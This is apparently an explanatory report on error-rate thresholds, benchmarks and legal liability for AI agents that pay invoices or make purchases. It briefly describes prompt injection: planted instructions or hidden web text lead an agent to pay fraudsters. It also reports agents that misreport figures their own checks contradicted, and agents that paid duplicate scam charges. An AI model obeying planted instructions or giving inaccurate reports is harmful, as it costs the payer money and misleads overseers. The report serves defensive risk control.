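A provider whose rate rises above the ceiling for a band must immediately tell its regulator how it plans to bring the rate down. It loses that band if the rate stays above the ceiling for two quarters in a row. For example, a provider with card fraud rates of 0.08% and then 0.07% in consecutive quarters must stop exempting payments between €100 and €250, but it can still exempt smaller ones. It can use the band again after one quarter at or below 0.06%, once it has sent the regulator the evidence.

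New EU payment law will probably change the details, but not soon. The agreed text of the Payment Services Regulation, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps an exemption based on risk analysis. It leaves the conditions and the method for calculating fraud rates to new EBA standards, with drafts due a year after the regulation enters into force. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), Parliament has tentatively scheduled its final vote for December 14, 2026, and most of the package won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

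### Multiplying the rate by the limit

Multiplying each card rate by its limit gives the average fraud on the largest exempt payment, if fraud takes the same share of every euro:

- 0.13% × €100 = €0.13
- 0.06% × €250 = €0.15
- 0.01% × €500 = €0.05

The first two results are almost the same, so between those bands the limit rises about as fast as the permitted fraud rate falls. The top band is stricter. If the result stayed at €0.15, a provider with a fraud rate of 0.03% could exempt €500 payments, but the rate must be 0.01% or lower. For credit transfers, the results are 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 cents. The annex gives no reasons for any of these figures. They aren't forecasts, because the fraud rate covers all payments, while the exempt ones have passed an extra risk check.

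The wholesaler's 1% error rate multiplied by its $1,000 threshold is $10, about 70 times the EU's figure for cards. The gap may be reasonable, because a clerk's review costs the wholesaler $4, while authentication takes a customer only a few seconds and so is worth doing to prevent an average loss of a few cents. Under the threshold formula, the wholesaler's limit is $10 divided by its error rate, as long as its other figures stay the same.

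### Britain's contactless limits

The EU sets fixed limits for contactless card payments in shops. A payment of up to €50 may skip authentication until the customer has spent €150 or made five payments since the last check, depending on whether the provider tracks the amount spent or the number of payments.

Since March 19, 2026, the UK has let providers with strong fraud controls choose their own contactless limits. The regulator, the FCA, expected most to keep their existing limits for the foreseeable future (*Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the guidance requires a provider to reasonably assess a payment as low-risk. The provider may consider the payment's amount, the total value or number of payments since the last check, and the customer's habits. It should also monitor its overall contactless fraud rate,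 because a significant rise could mean that it is exempting payments it shouldn't.

The guidance, as Lewis Silkin describes it, doesn't specify how large a rise must be to count as significant. A British provider can therefore use what it knows about its own customers, but it isn't required to lower a limit at any fixed number. It must refund customers for unauthorised fraud, which gives it a reason to be careful.

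A company setting limits for its own agent has the same freedom as a British provider, but no regulator supervises it. The finance manager who raised the limit may be reluctant to admit the mistake. The EU's method is safer here because the manager can write down in advance the error rate at which the limit will fall.

### Fraud rates leave out most of an agent's mistakes

The wholesaler can copy the EU's method but not its percentages, because fraud rates and agent error rates count different payments. If the agent mistakenly pays a genuine supplier twice under a valid mandate, the bank's fraud rate doesn't change. A thief who logs in with the manager's password and empties the account has committed fraud, but the agent has made no mistake. Only some payments, such as one the agent makes on a forged invoice, count as both fraud and agent error.

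Fraud is also easier to notice, because people who find a stranger's purchases on their card statement usually complain. A supplier who receives $640 twice may say nothing, so the wholesaler has to look for such errors.

Fraud took about 0.002% of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, or €4.2 billion, according to a report by the EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank. This rate is not a benchmark for an invoice agent, because most of the agent's errors are not fraud. But the report also describes a growing problem in which criminals manipulate people into making payments themselves. Agents share this problem, because a planted instruction can lead an agent to pay under its own valid mandate. Authentication does little in either case, because the payer is genuine.

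### Deciding what counts as an error

For the invoice agent, a payment is wrong if it goes to the wrong account, is for the wrong amount, repeats an earlier payment or covers a charge the company doesn't owe. An invoice the agent fails to pay is a nuisance, and the company should count it separately.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested agents on finding and reporting one figure from an archive of scanned Treasury records. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 60.0% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.8%, but Argon often ran out of time and was usually right when it answered, while Opus answered quickly and misread more. If they were paying invoices, Argon's failures would mostly cause delays, and more of Opus's would send the wrong sum. The wrong answers often had just one wrong digit, and agents tended to report the printed figure even when their own check contradicted it.

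The company should judge each payment by what happened at the bank, not by the agent's report. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) graded agents on the final state of a company's databases and failed any attempt with a wrong, missing or unnecessary change. Many failed attempts had ended cleanly after valid actions, so checking the log for failed steps would not have caught them.

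Someone other than the clerk who approved the payments should draw completed payments at random and compare the bank's record of each with the invoice, the order and the delivery note. For payments the agent drafted, the error count has to include errors the clerk stopped, because the agent made those too.

The company should then calculate the error rate both by number of payments and by value. The wholesaler's agent makes about 800 small payments a month, worth $240,000. Eight wrong payments of $60 each are 1% of the payments but only 0.2% of the money. Two wrong payments of $950 each are 0.25% of the payments and 0.8% of the money. The rate by number shows how often the agent makes mistakes, and a rise can be an early warning even when the amounts are trivial. The rate by value is closer to what the company could lose. If the agent pays $940 on a $640 invoice, only the extra $300 should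 count as wrong, but a payment to the wrong account should count in full.

Like the EU's rate, both should include money that the company later recovers. The threshold formula already allows for recovery, so excluding recovered payments would count the recovery twice.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the checker examines 300 payments and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, since an agent that gets one payment in 200 wrong has a 22% chance of making 300 correct payments in a row.

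If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean payments in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual approach is to find the rate at which this chance is only 5%. Any higher rate would make such a clean record even less likely. The solution is very close to

*p* = 3 / *n*,

which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. For 300 clean payments, it is 1%.

| Error rate to support | Clean payments needed | Time at 800 a month, if someone checks them all |
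|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | About 8 working days |
| 0.13% | About 2,300 | About 3 months |
| 0.06% | 5,000 | About 6 months |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | More than 3 years |

If the checker finds one error in 300 payments, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The company would then need about 475 payments with no more than one error to support a bound of 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every error. If the only evidence is that a clerk approved 300 drafts in a row, and the clerk catches 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the bound rises from 1% to more than 7%. A long run of approvals from a careless reviewer therefore gives almost no reason to raise a limit.

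The 300 payments must also be independent, and invoices often aren't. Suppose they come from 30 suppliers with ten invoices each, and the agent either understands a supplier's layout or doesn't. The 300 payments then amount to only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 10%. Real invoices fall between this case and full independence. The remedy is to spread the sample across many suppliers, layouts and amounts, and to be suspicious of a clean record built on one supplier's weekly bill.

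Samples often miss rare, large losses. Suppose one payment in 2,000 lets in an attacker who takes the full daily limit of $15,000, and the company recovers none of it. The average cost is $7.50 per payment, five times that of ordinary errors on 1% of the small invoices after recoveries. Yet a sample of 300 payments would contain no such attack 86% of the time, and a sample of 2,300 would miss it about a third of the time. Attackers also respond to the limit, so a record from the months when the agent could pay only $250 doesn't show what they will try when it can pay $2,000.

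A clean record can therefore justify a higher approval threshold, but not a higher hard limit or cumulative limit, which should still depend on how much the company can afford to lose.

### Error rates in 2026 tests

The published test closest to an agent spending a company's money is *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), from BlockRun, a company that operates a gateway to AI models. It tested 12 models on the same 80 purchasing tasks. The sellers were simulated, but the agents made real payments in the digital currency USDC. Some sellers asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, or quoted more than their listed price.

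Of the 960 attempts, 175 failed, and 119 of those included a payment or budget error. Results varied widely between models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one task and made no payment or budget errors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for the same data, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

The three best results showed no money errors in 80 tasks, but that still leaves an upper bound on the error rate of 3/80, or about 3.8%. On the wholesaler's figures, that bound would support unreviewed payments of only about $270. Each model tried each task only once. The budgets were also tiny, so the results don't show whether larger sums would have made a difference.

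The failure rate also depends on how many sellers are dishonest. Sonnet 5.5 failed three of the 54 tasks that mainly tested calculation or budgeting, and 19 of the 26 built around traps. A company with honest suppliers would see a failure rate closer to the first figure until a fraudster contacted it. Duplicate charges and inflated prices accounted for most of the recorded scams, and ordinary software can catch both by comparing each request with past receipts and the price list. Chen and colleagues recommend running such checks before payment.

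Other tests measured whether agents can repeat a success. Li, Ko and colleagues had 18 models attempt 507 workflows, including order changes and refunds, 20 times each. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 40 tasks in construction finance, such as coding invoices and holding payments over insurance certificates. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming.

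| Test | Model | Right on one try | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 tries) |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 tries) |
| *CFAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67% | 38% (5 tries) |
| Kelly and colleagues | Five best models | 96% to 98% | 85.8% on average (repeats and close variants) |

An agent that pays a supplier's monthly bill is in effect repeating one task 12 times a year. If it gets each payment right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it pays about 89% of such suppliers correctly all year.

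The errors in these tests were far from independent, though. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every attempt at every workflow, it would have got all 20 attempts right on about 0.03% of workflows. It did so on 47.5%, so it must handle about half of them very reliably and fail often on many of the others. A company that can tell the two groups apart can let the agent act alone on the reliable group and have it draft the rest. Testing one invoice 20 times is also no substitute for testing 20 different invoices, because reliability varies so much from task to task.

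None of these percentages is a forecast for the wholesaler. A failed workflow often means unfinished work rather than lost money, and the models in *CFAgentBench* are well behind the best available. Kelly and colleagues used single questions, not tasks with tools, and based them on questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, their test is relevant to an agent that reads scanned invoices, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

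### Starting and raising a limit

The company should set minimum results before testing begins, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. The paper also recommends reporting each measure separately instead of blending them into one score. An average could hide, for example, that an agent records invoices accurately but sometimes pays them twice. The paper suggests more test runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly.

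A new agent starts with drafts only, because there is no record to justify anything more. Someone rechecks the drafts carefully, and the limit rises with the number of clean ones. The $10 rule gives the steps:

| Clean, varied payments | Upper bound on the error rate | Limit for unreviewed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | $0 |
| 75 | 4% | $250 |
| 300 | 1% | $1,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | $2,000 |

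The evidence must come from payments of the size that the wholesaler wants to allow. Hundreds of clean $300 invoices don't show that the agent can handle $1,800 ones. The agent already drafts the larger payments, so those drafts can supply the evidence. If it drafts 60 a month between $1,000 and $2,000, collecting 600 clean ones takes ten months. Raising the limit would save at most $240 a month in reviews, so the wholesaler loses little by waiting.

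The manager should make decisions on fixed dates and count every result since the last decision. Otherwise, even an error-prone agent will eventually produce a good run. An agent that gets 1.5% of payments wrong has only about a 1% chance of getting every payment right in a single test of 300. But if the manager waits for 300 correct payments in a row, the agent will get there after about 6,100 payments on average, or less than eight months.

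The company should record the sample, the errors and the reasons for each increase. India's central bank published no sample or error figures when it tripled its limit for recurring payments.

### Lowering or suspending it

Once the agent is paying up to $1,000 alone, the wholesaler could check a random 300 of its roughly 2,400 small payments each quarter, at a cost of about $1,200. If more than three are wrong, the observed error rate is above 1%, and the limit falls to the amount the new rate supports. With six errors, for example, the rate is 2% and the limit becomes $500. With one to three errors, the limit stays the same.

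This rule will sometimes be wrong. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would lose its limit through bad luck in about 1 in 15 quarters, while an agent with a true rate of 2% would lose it in about 85% of quarters. Waiting for two bad quarters in a row, as the EU does, would make unlucky reductions very rare but leave a bad agent at the old limit for at least three more months. The wholesaler can act sooner because a mistaken reduction only leads to some extra reviewing.

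The payment system should switch the agent back to drafts immediately, without waiting for the quarterly count, if money goes to an account that isn't on the list, the same payment goes out repeatedly, the agent follows an instruction planted in a document, or its log doesn't match the bank's. Each of these suggests a fault that could affect many payments, even if the error rate has been low until then. The agent can keep preparing payments while someone finds the cause, but the limit returns only after the fault is fixed and a new sample shows no errors.

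### After a change of model, tools or task

An error rate applies only to the combination of model, software and task for which it was measured. *TreasuryQA Bench* defines each agent it tests by its exact model, provider, surrounding software and reasoning effort, and a company should keep its records the same way. The contrast between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 shows that one model's record can be a poor guide to another's, even when the same company makes both.

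| What changes | What happens to the limit |
|---|---|
| The model or its version | Back to drafts, then a replay of old invoices, then a restart at $250 |
| The software that reads invoices | Back to drafts until a new sample of amounts and account numbers is clean |
| The task, for example from invoices to refunds | A separate limit for the new task, starting with drafts |
| A new supplier | Drafts for that supplier's first few invoices; no change for the others |

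In a replay, the new model processes several hundred past invoices with the payment function disconnected, and software compares its drafts with the known correct payments. The set should include every invoice that the old model got wrong, along with some duplicates and altered account numbers. A replay takes hours instead of weeks and can reveal that a new model is worse. It can't show how the model will handle next month's invoices, so the agent still has to earn back its old limit with real payments. At 800 payments a month, returning to a $1,000 limit takes about eight working days if someone checks every payment.

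Keeping the same model is also risky, because newer ones may be much better. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on its test within six months. But the company's contract with the agent's supplier should require notice before the supplier switches models.

A better model may also make the reviewer's job harder. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested 20 agents on building financial spreadsheets. The stronger agents made far fewer construction mistakes, such as booking a payroll-tax payment as money coming in, but they misread information and misjudged professional practice about as often as the weaker ones. A clerk can spot a payment with the wrong sign more easily than a plausible misreading of a contract. After changing models, the wholesaler should also plant new test errors among the drafts the clerk reviews,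 because a catch rate measured on the old model's mistakes may overstate how many of the new model's mistakes the clerk will catch.

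## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly, and what must a person approve by law?

The threshold formula includes only money the payer never gets back, so the right threshold depends partly on who bears the loss. If a bank, a shop or the agent's provider must refund a wrong payment, the payer has less reason to review it.

Suppose the law capped the payer's loss at $50 per purchase, whatever the price. If the agent gets 1% of purchases wrong and a reviewer stops 80% of the errors, a review would save the payer at most 40 cents on average, so a $4 review would not be worth its cost to the payer even for a $5,000 purchase. Someone else would bear the rest of the loss, though, and might respond by refusing payments made by agents. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, from the US law firm Goodwin, points out that banks may restrict or forbid agents' use of their cards and accounts.

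US law does have a $50 cap, but it protects people from thieves, not from their own agents.

### One wrong purchase, paid for in three ways

How much a shopper loses from a wrong payment depends on the payment method and on whether the shopper's own agent or a thief made the payment. For example, an agent told to buy a printer for at most $300 might buy one for $500 from a shop that doesn't accept returns, or a thief might steal the shopper's payment details and buy the same printer.

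If the $500 came from a consumer's bank account, a federal rule called Regulation E applies. According to the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, consumers who let someone else make transfers are "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. The shopper therefore bears the whole loss, unless they had already told the bank that the agent could no longer pay. Switching the agent off in its own app may not be enough, because the bank has to receive the notice.

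The thief's purchase is an unauthorised transfer, and *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), limits how much the shopper can lose. A shopper who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. A slower shopper can lose up to $500, but anything above $50 must come from purchases that a prompt report would have prevented. If the thief buys the printer on the first day, the slower shopper still loses $50, but if the thief buys it on the fifth day and the shopper hasn't called the bank, the loss can be the full $500. If the shopper doesn't report a theft within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it, the cap no longer applies to thefts after those 60 days. The CFPB explains that carelessness doesn't raise these amounts, even if the shopper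 wrote the PIN on the card.

Regulation Z covers credit cards. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, a cardholder owes at most $50 when a thief uses the card, and nothing if the thief ordered online with only the details printed on it. If the cardholder trusted someone with the card and that person exceeds their authority, the cardholder is again liable for the full amount.

If a shop refuses to resolve a dispute, for example over goods that never arrived, credit card users can also make their claim against the card issuer. The claim can't exceed what they still owe for the purchase, so someone who has paid off $200 of the $500 can contest only $300. The claim must also be valid against the shop, and a shop that delivered exactly the printer the agent ordered has done nothing wrong. Goodwin expects some consumers to say that the shop failed to deliver as agreed when they merely dislike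 the purchase. If the claim succeeds, the shop usually loses the money.

Companies get only part of this protection. The $50 cap also applies to business cards, although a card issuer and a business with ten or more employee cards can agree on a higher cap. The right to raise complaints against the issuer applies only to consumer credit.

The wholesaler pays its suppliers by bank transfer, which comes under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly the same form. Under New York's version, a payment order binds the company "whether or not authorized" if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith (New York State Senate, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, 2025). A thief who logs in with the right credentials can therefore cost a company the full $500, although another section of the code allows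 some exceptions.

| How the $500 moved | Payer's loss if a thief used stolen details | Payer's loss if the agent exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's bank account or debit card | $50 with a prompt report, up to $500 or more without one | $500 |
| Consumer's credit card | At most $50 | $500, unless the buyer has a valid claim against the shop |
| Company's bank transfer | Usually $500, if the bank followed the agreed procedure | Usually $500, if the bank followed the agreed procedure |

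For an agent's own mistakes, the payer should assume there is no legal right to a refund and count only refunds that suppliers are likely to make voluntarily. Even a legally required refund may take weeks to arrive. The hard limit should still depend on the full amount.

### Giving the bank a copy of the limits

Under Article 4A, the wholesaler has a good reason to register its agent's limits with the bank. To hold the wholesaler to an unauthorised payment, the bank must prove that it also followed any recorded instruction about which payments it may accept. If the wholesaler has told the bank to accept at most $1,000 at a time from the agent's login, and the bank lets through $4,700, the bank can't rely on its security procedure to pass on the loss. It could still argue that the agent had authority to bind the wholesaler, but that is difficult to argue when the bank had the limit on file.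 A limit that exists only in the agent's prompt doesn't give the wholesaler this protection.

The bank may ignore an instruction that conflicts with its agreement with the customer or arrives too late to act on, so the limit is safest in the agreement.

A court decides whether a security procedure was commercially reasonable by looking at factors such as the size, type and frequency of the company's usual payments and what else the bank offered. Say the bank offers a separate login for the agent with its own limit, and the wholesaler turns it down because sharing the manager's login is easier. If the bank's offer was reasonable and the wholesaler agreed on record to be bound by payments made the easier way, the law treats the weaker procedure as reasonable too. The wholesaler would then find it very hard to recover a loss that the separate login would have prevented.

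### When a fraudster takes over the agent

Prompt injection is hard to place in either column of the table. If hidden text on a web page leads the agent to send a fraudster $500, the payment looks like an agent exceeding its authority, because the shopper's own agent sent it, but it also looks like theft, because a criminal caused it.

The two federal rules differ slightly on fraud. Under the commentary on Regulation Z, a credit card transaction is unauthorised if someone obtained the card by fraud "or otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud. A fraudster who plants instructions for an agent has arguably initiated the transaction this way. The matching comment on Regulation E mentions only a person who obtained the card or code from the consumer.

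The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* add that people tricked into revealing their account details to a fraudster haven't given the fraudster access in the legal sense, so they keep their protection. That would help the account holder if the agent leaked the details and a thief used them, but less so if the agent made the transfer itself and the thief never saw the details.

The victim therefore seems to have a better case with a credit card than with a debit card. But this rests on a few words of commentary about dishonest people, which a court could read differently. Until a court rules, a company should count such losses as its own.

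### Where lawyers disagree

Goodwin considers the division of losses between customers and banks largely settled, because anyone who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows. A shopper probably can't avoid this responsibility by arguing that software is not a "person" who exceeded their authority, even though Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. The transfer doesn't count as unauthorised, because the shopper either made it, using the agent as a tool, or gave access to the company that runs the agent and made the transfer.

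Davis Wright Tremaine, another US law firm, is more cautious. Its *The Next AI Frontier* (October 2025) noted that courts had yet to apply agency law, which governs when one person can bind another, to autonomous AI. The firm expects disputes to start with whether the agent stayed within its authority. This is fairly easy to establish if the instruction was to buy two concert tickets at up to $400 each, but harder if it was to buy "my regular grocery order", which leaves the agent some discretion. Goodwin's later analysis cites no such ruling either. The Air Canada case concerned what a chatbot told a customer, not a payment.

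Goodwin sees the greatest uncertainty in disputes between users and the companies that provide agents. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the traveller set but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller can argue that any ticket obviously has to be usable, while the provider can reply that the traveller never specified a minimum connection time. Goodwin expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

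Courts will probably look first at the provider's terms of service, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Terms for early AI assistants generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required users to cover claims arising from its use. A court may refuse to enforce terms that are hidden or grossly unfair, but a company can't be sure it will.

The wholesaler can reduce the uncertainty when it buys the agent, for example by having the provider agree to refund any payment outside the mandate. It could then treat those losses as recoverable, as long as the provider can afford to pay. A duplicate payment of $640 to a listed supplier would still be the wholesaler's loss, because it would be within the mandate.

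### Contracts that nobody has read

An agent can also cost a company money by placing an order that the company must pay for later. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for US states, covered such orders in its *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) of 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, and New York has a similar law.

Under UETA, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed its terms. The drafters regarded an "electronic agent" as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. If a company's computer orders stock whenever supplies run low, those orders count as the company's.

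The drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. They also wrote that the intention behind an automated contract comes from "the programing and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that with AI tools, one company programs the agent and someone else uses it. If a developer built an agent to favour its partner shops, a purchase might reflect the developer's intention more than the user's. Proskauer doubts this would free the user from the contract, but thinks a larger conflict of interest could raise harder questions.

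UETA protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. Suppose a café owner orders cups through a wholesaler's automated sales system and types 1,000 instead of 100. If the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, the owner can cancel the order. To do so, the owner must report the mistake promptly, return the cups and not have benefited from them. The wholesaler can't remove this right in its terms. But if it shows the full order on a confirmation screen before accepting it, and the owner confirms the wrong number, the ordinary law of mistake applies instead.

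The café owner's right doesn't cover errors by the buyer's own agent. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent orders 1,000 boxes instead of 100, the drafters' comments class this as a system error, which the law of mistake also normally governs. Proskauer suggests that UETA's section on errors might still help when an agent misreads a request or invents a detail.

The wording supports this mainly when the two companies have agreed on a way to catch errors. For example, the wholesaler and its packaging supplier could agree that the supplier will phone to confirm any order above 500 boxes. If the supplier skips the call, and the call would have revealed the mistake, the wholesaler can cancel, provided it followed its own part of the procedure. The rule covers errors by machines as well as people. This protection is cheap for a company whose agent orders from a few regular suppliers.

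### What the law requires a person to approve

These US rules determine who bears the loss after an agent pays wrongly, but none of them requires a person to approve the payment. Identity checks come closer to a legal duty of approval. India requires them for recurring payments above ₹15,000, and the EU requires them for most online payments.

Britain has similar checks, and its rules fit agents badly. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require the customer's explicit consent to start a payment, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). Strong customer authentication may also require a fingerprint, which an agent doesn't have, according to *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by UK lawyers at Pinsent Masons.

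Payment providers in Britain generally bear the loss from unauthorised payments, but it is harder to tell whether a payment was authorised when an agent made it. A user who gives an agent £100 a month hasn't approved any particular purchase. Pinsent Masons suggests asking what the user authorised the agent to do, and then whether the purchase was within those limits. By that test, the user would have authorised a £40 purchase even if the agent bought the wrong shoes, but not a £140 purchase. Whoever deployed the agent might share responsibility for the £140.

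Pinsent Masons considers it unclear whether the consumer, the AI developer, the payment provider or the shop currently bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly. British payment providers must reimburse people whom criminals trick into sending money, and the firm thinks this rule will probably need to be extended to cover agents that are tricked.

The FCA had held that its existing rules were sufficient for decisions made with AI, but on March 25, 2026, it said it would consider whether payment regulation needs to change for agents. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has since said that accountability must remain clear and that firms must design agents with the right human oversight. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that a person can realistically be involved in every action an agent takes.

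HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026) took up the same questions in July. The Treasury acknowledges that the 2017 regulations predate this kind of AI and may not fully accommodate it. It asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but proposes no answers. Separately, the government has committed to start repealing the detailed authentication rules so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. The new rules could allow a signed mandate to replace a fingerprint on each payment, but the Treasury hasn't said that they will.

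The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, stop the system safely, and remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. People must therefore be able to intervene, but they don't generally have to approve each action. Bank transfers are hard to reverse, however, so a high-risk system that makes payments might meet the requirement most simply by preparing drafts.

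This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, it is August 2, 2028.

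The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that only buys packaging and pays invoices probably falls outside it, but might be covered if the wholesaler also let it decide which employees receive bonuses or which customers may buy on credit. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, so a company with a borderline case should check the final version.

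### Card network rules and voluntary guidance

Card network rules aren't laws, but they bind the banks, shops and payment companies that join the network. Under Visa's rules, for example, companies that offer AI agents that make payments must register, verify the user's instructions and keep records. Goodwin notes that following such rules probably protects a company from the network's fines, but not from claims by the company's own customers.

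Network rules can also protect cardholders beyond what the law requires. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, their "zero liability" terms can spare cardholders even the $50, subject to conditions. The card issuer can often pass the loss on to the shop, unless the shop has good evidence that the cardholder authorised the purchase. A signed mandate might provide that evidence.

Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary. In it, IMDA advises organisations to define when a person must approve an action. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, including those that could create legal liability, and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. It also suggests letting users set their own amount above which a purchase needs approval.

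IMDA's framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that could require approval. This list is better read as a set of options than as a ban on autonomous payments, because the same framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that approvers could also have to explain their decisions in writing.

IMDA also recommends auditing approvers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Neither figure measures whether approvers catch errors, so the wholesaler would still need to test them with planted errors.
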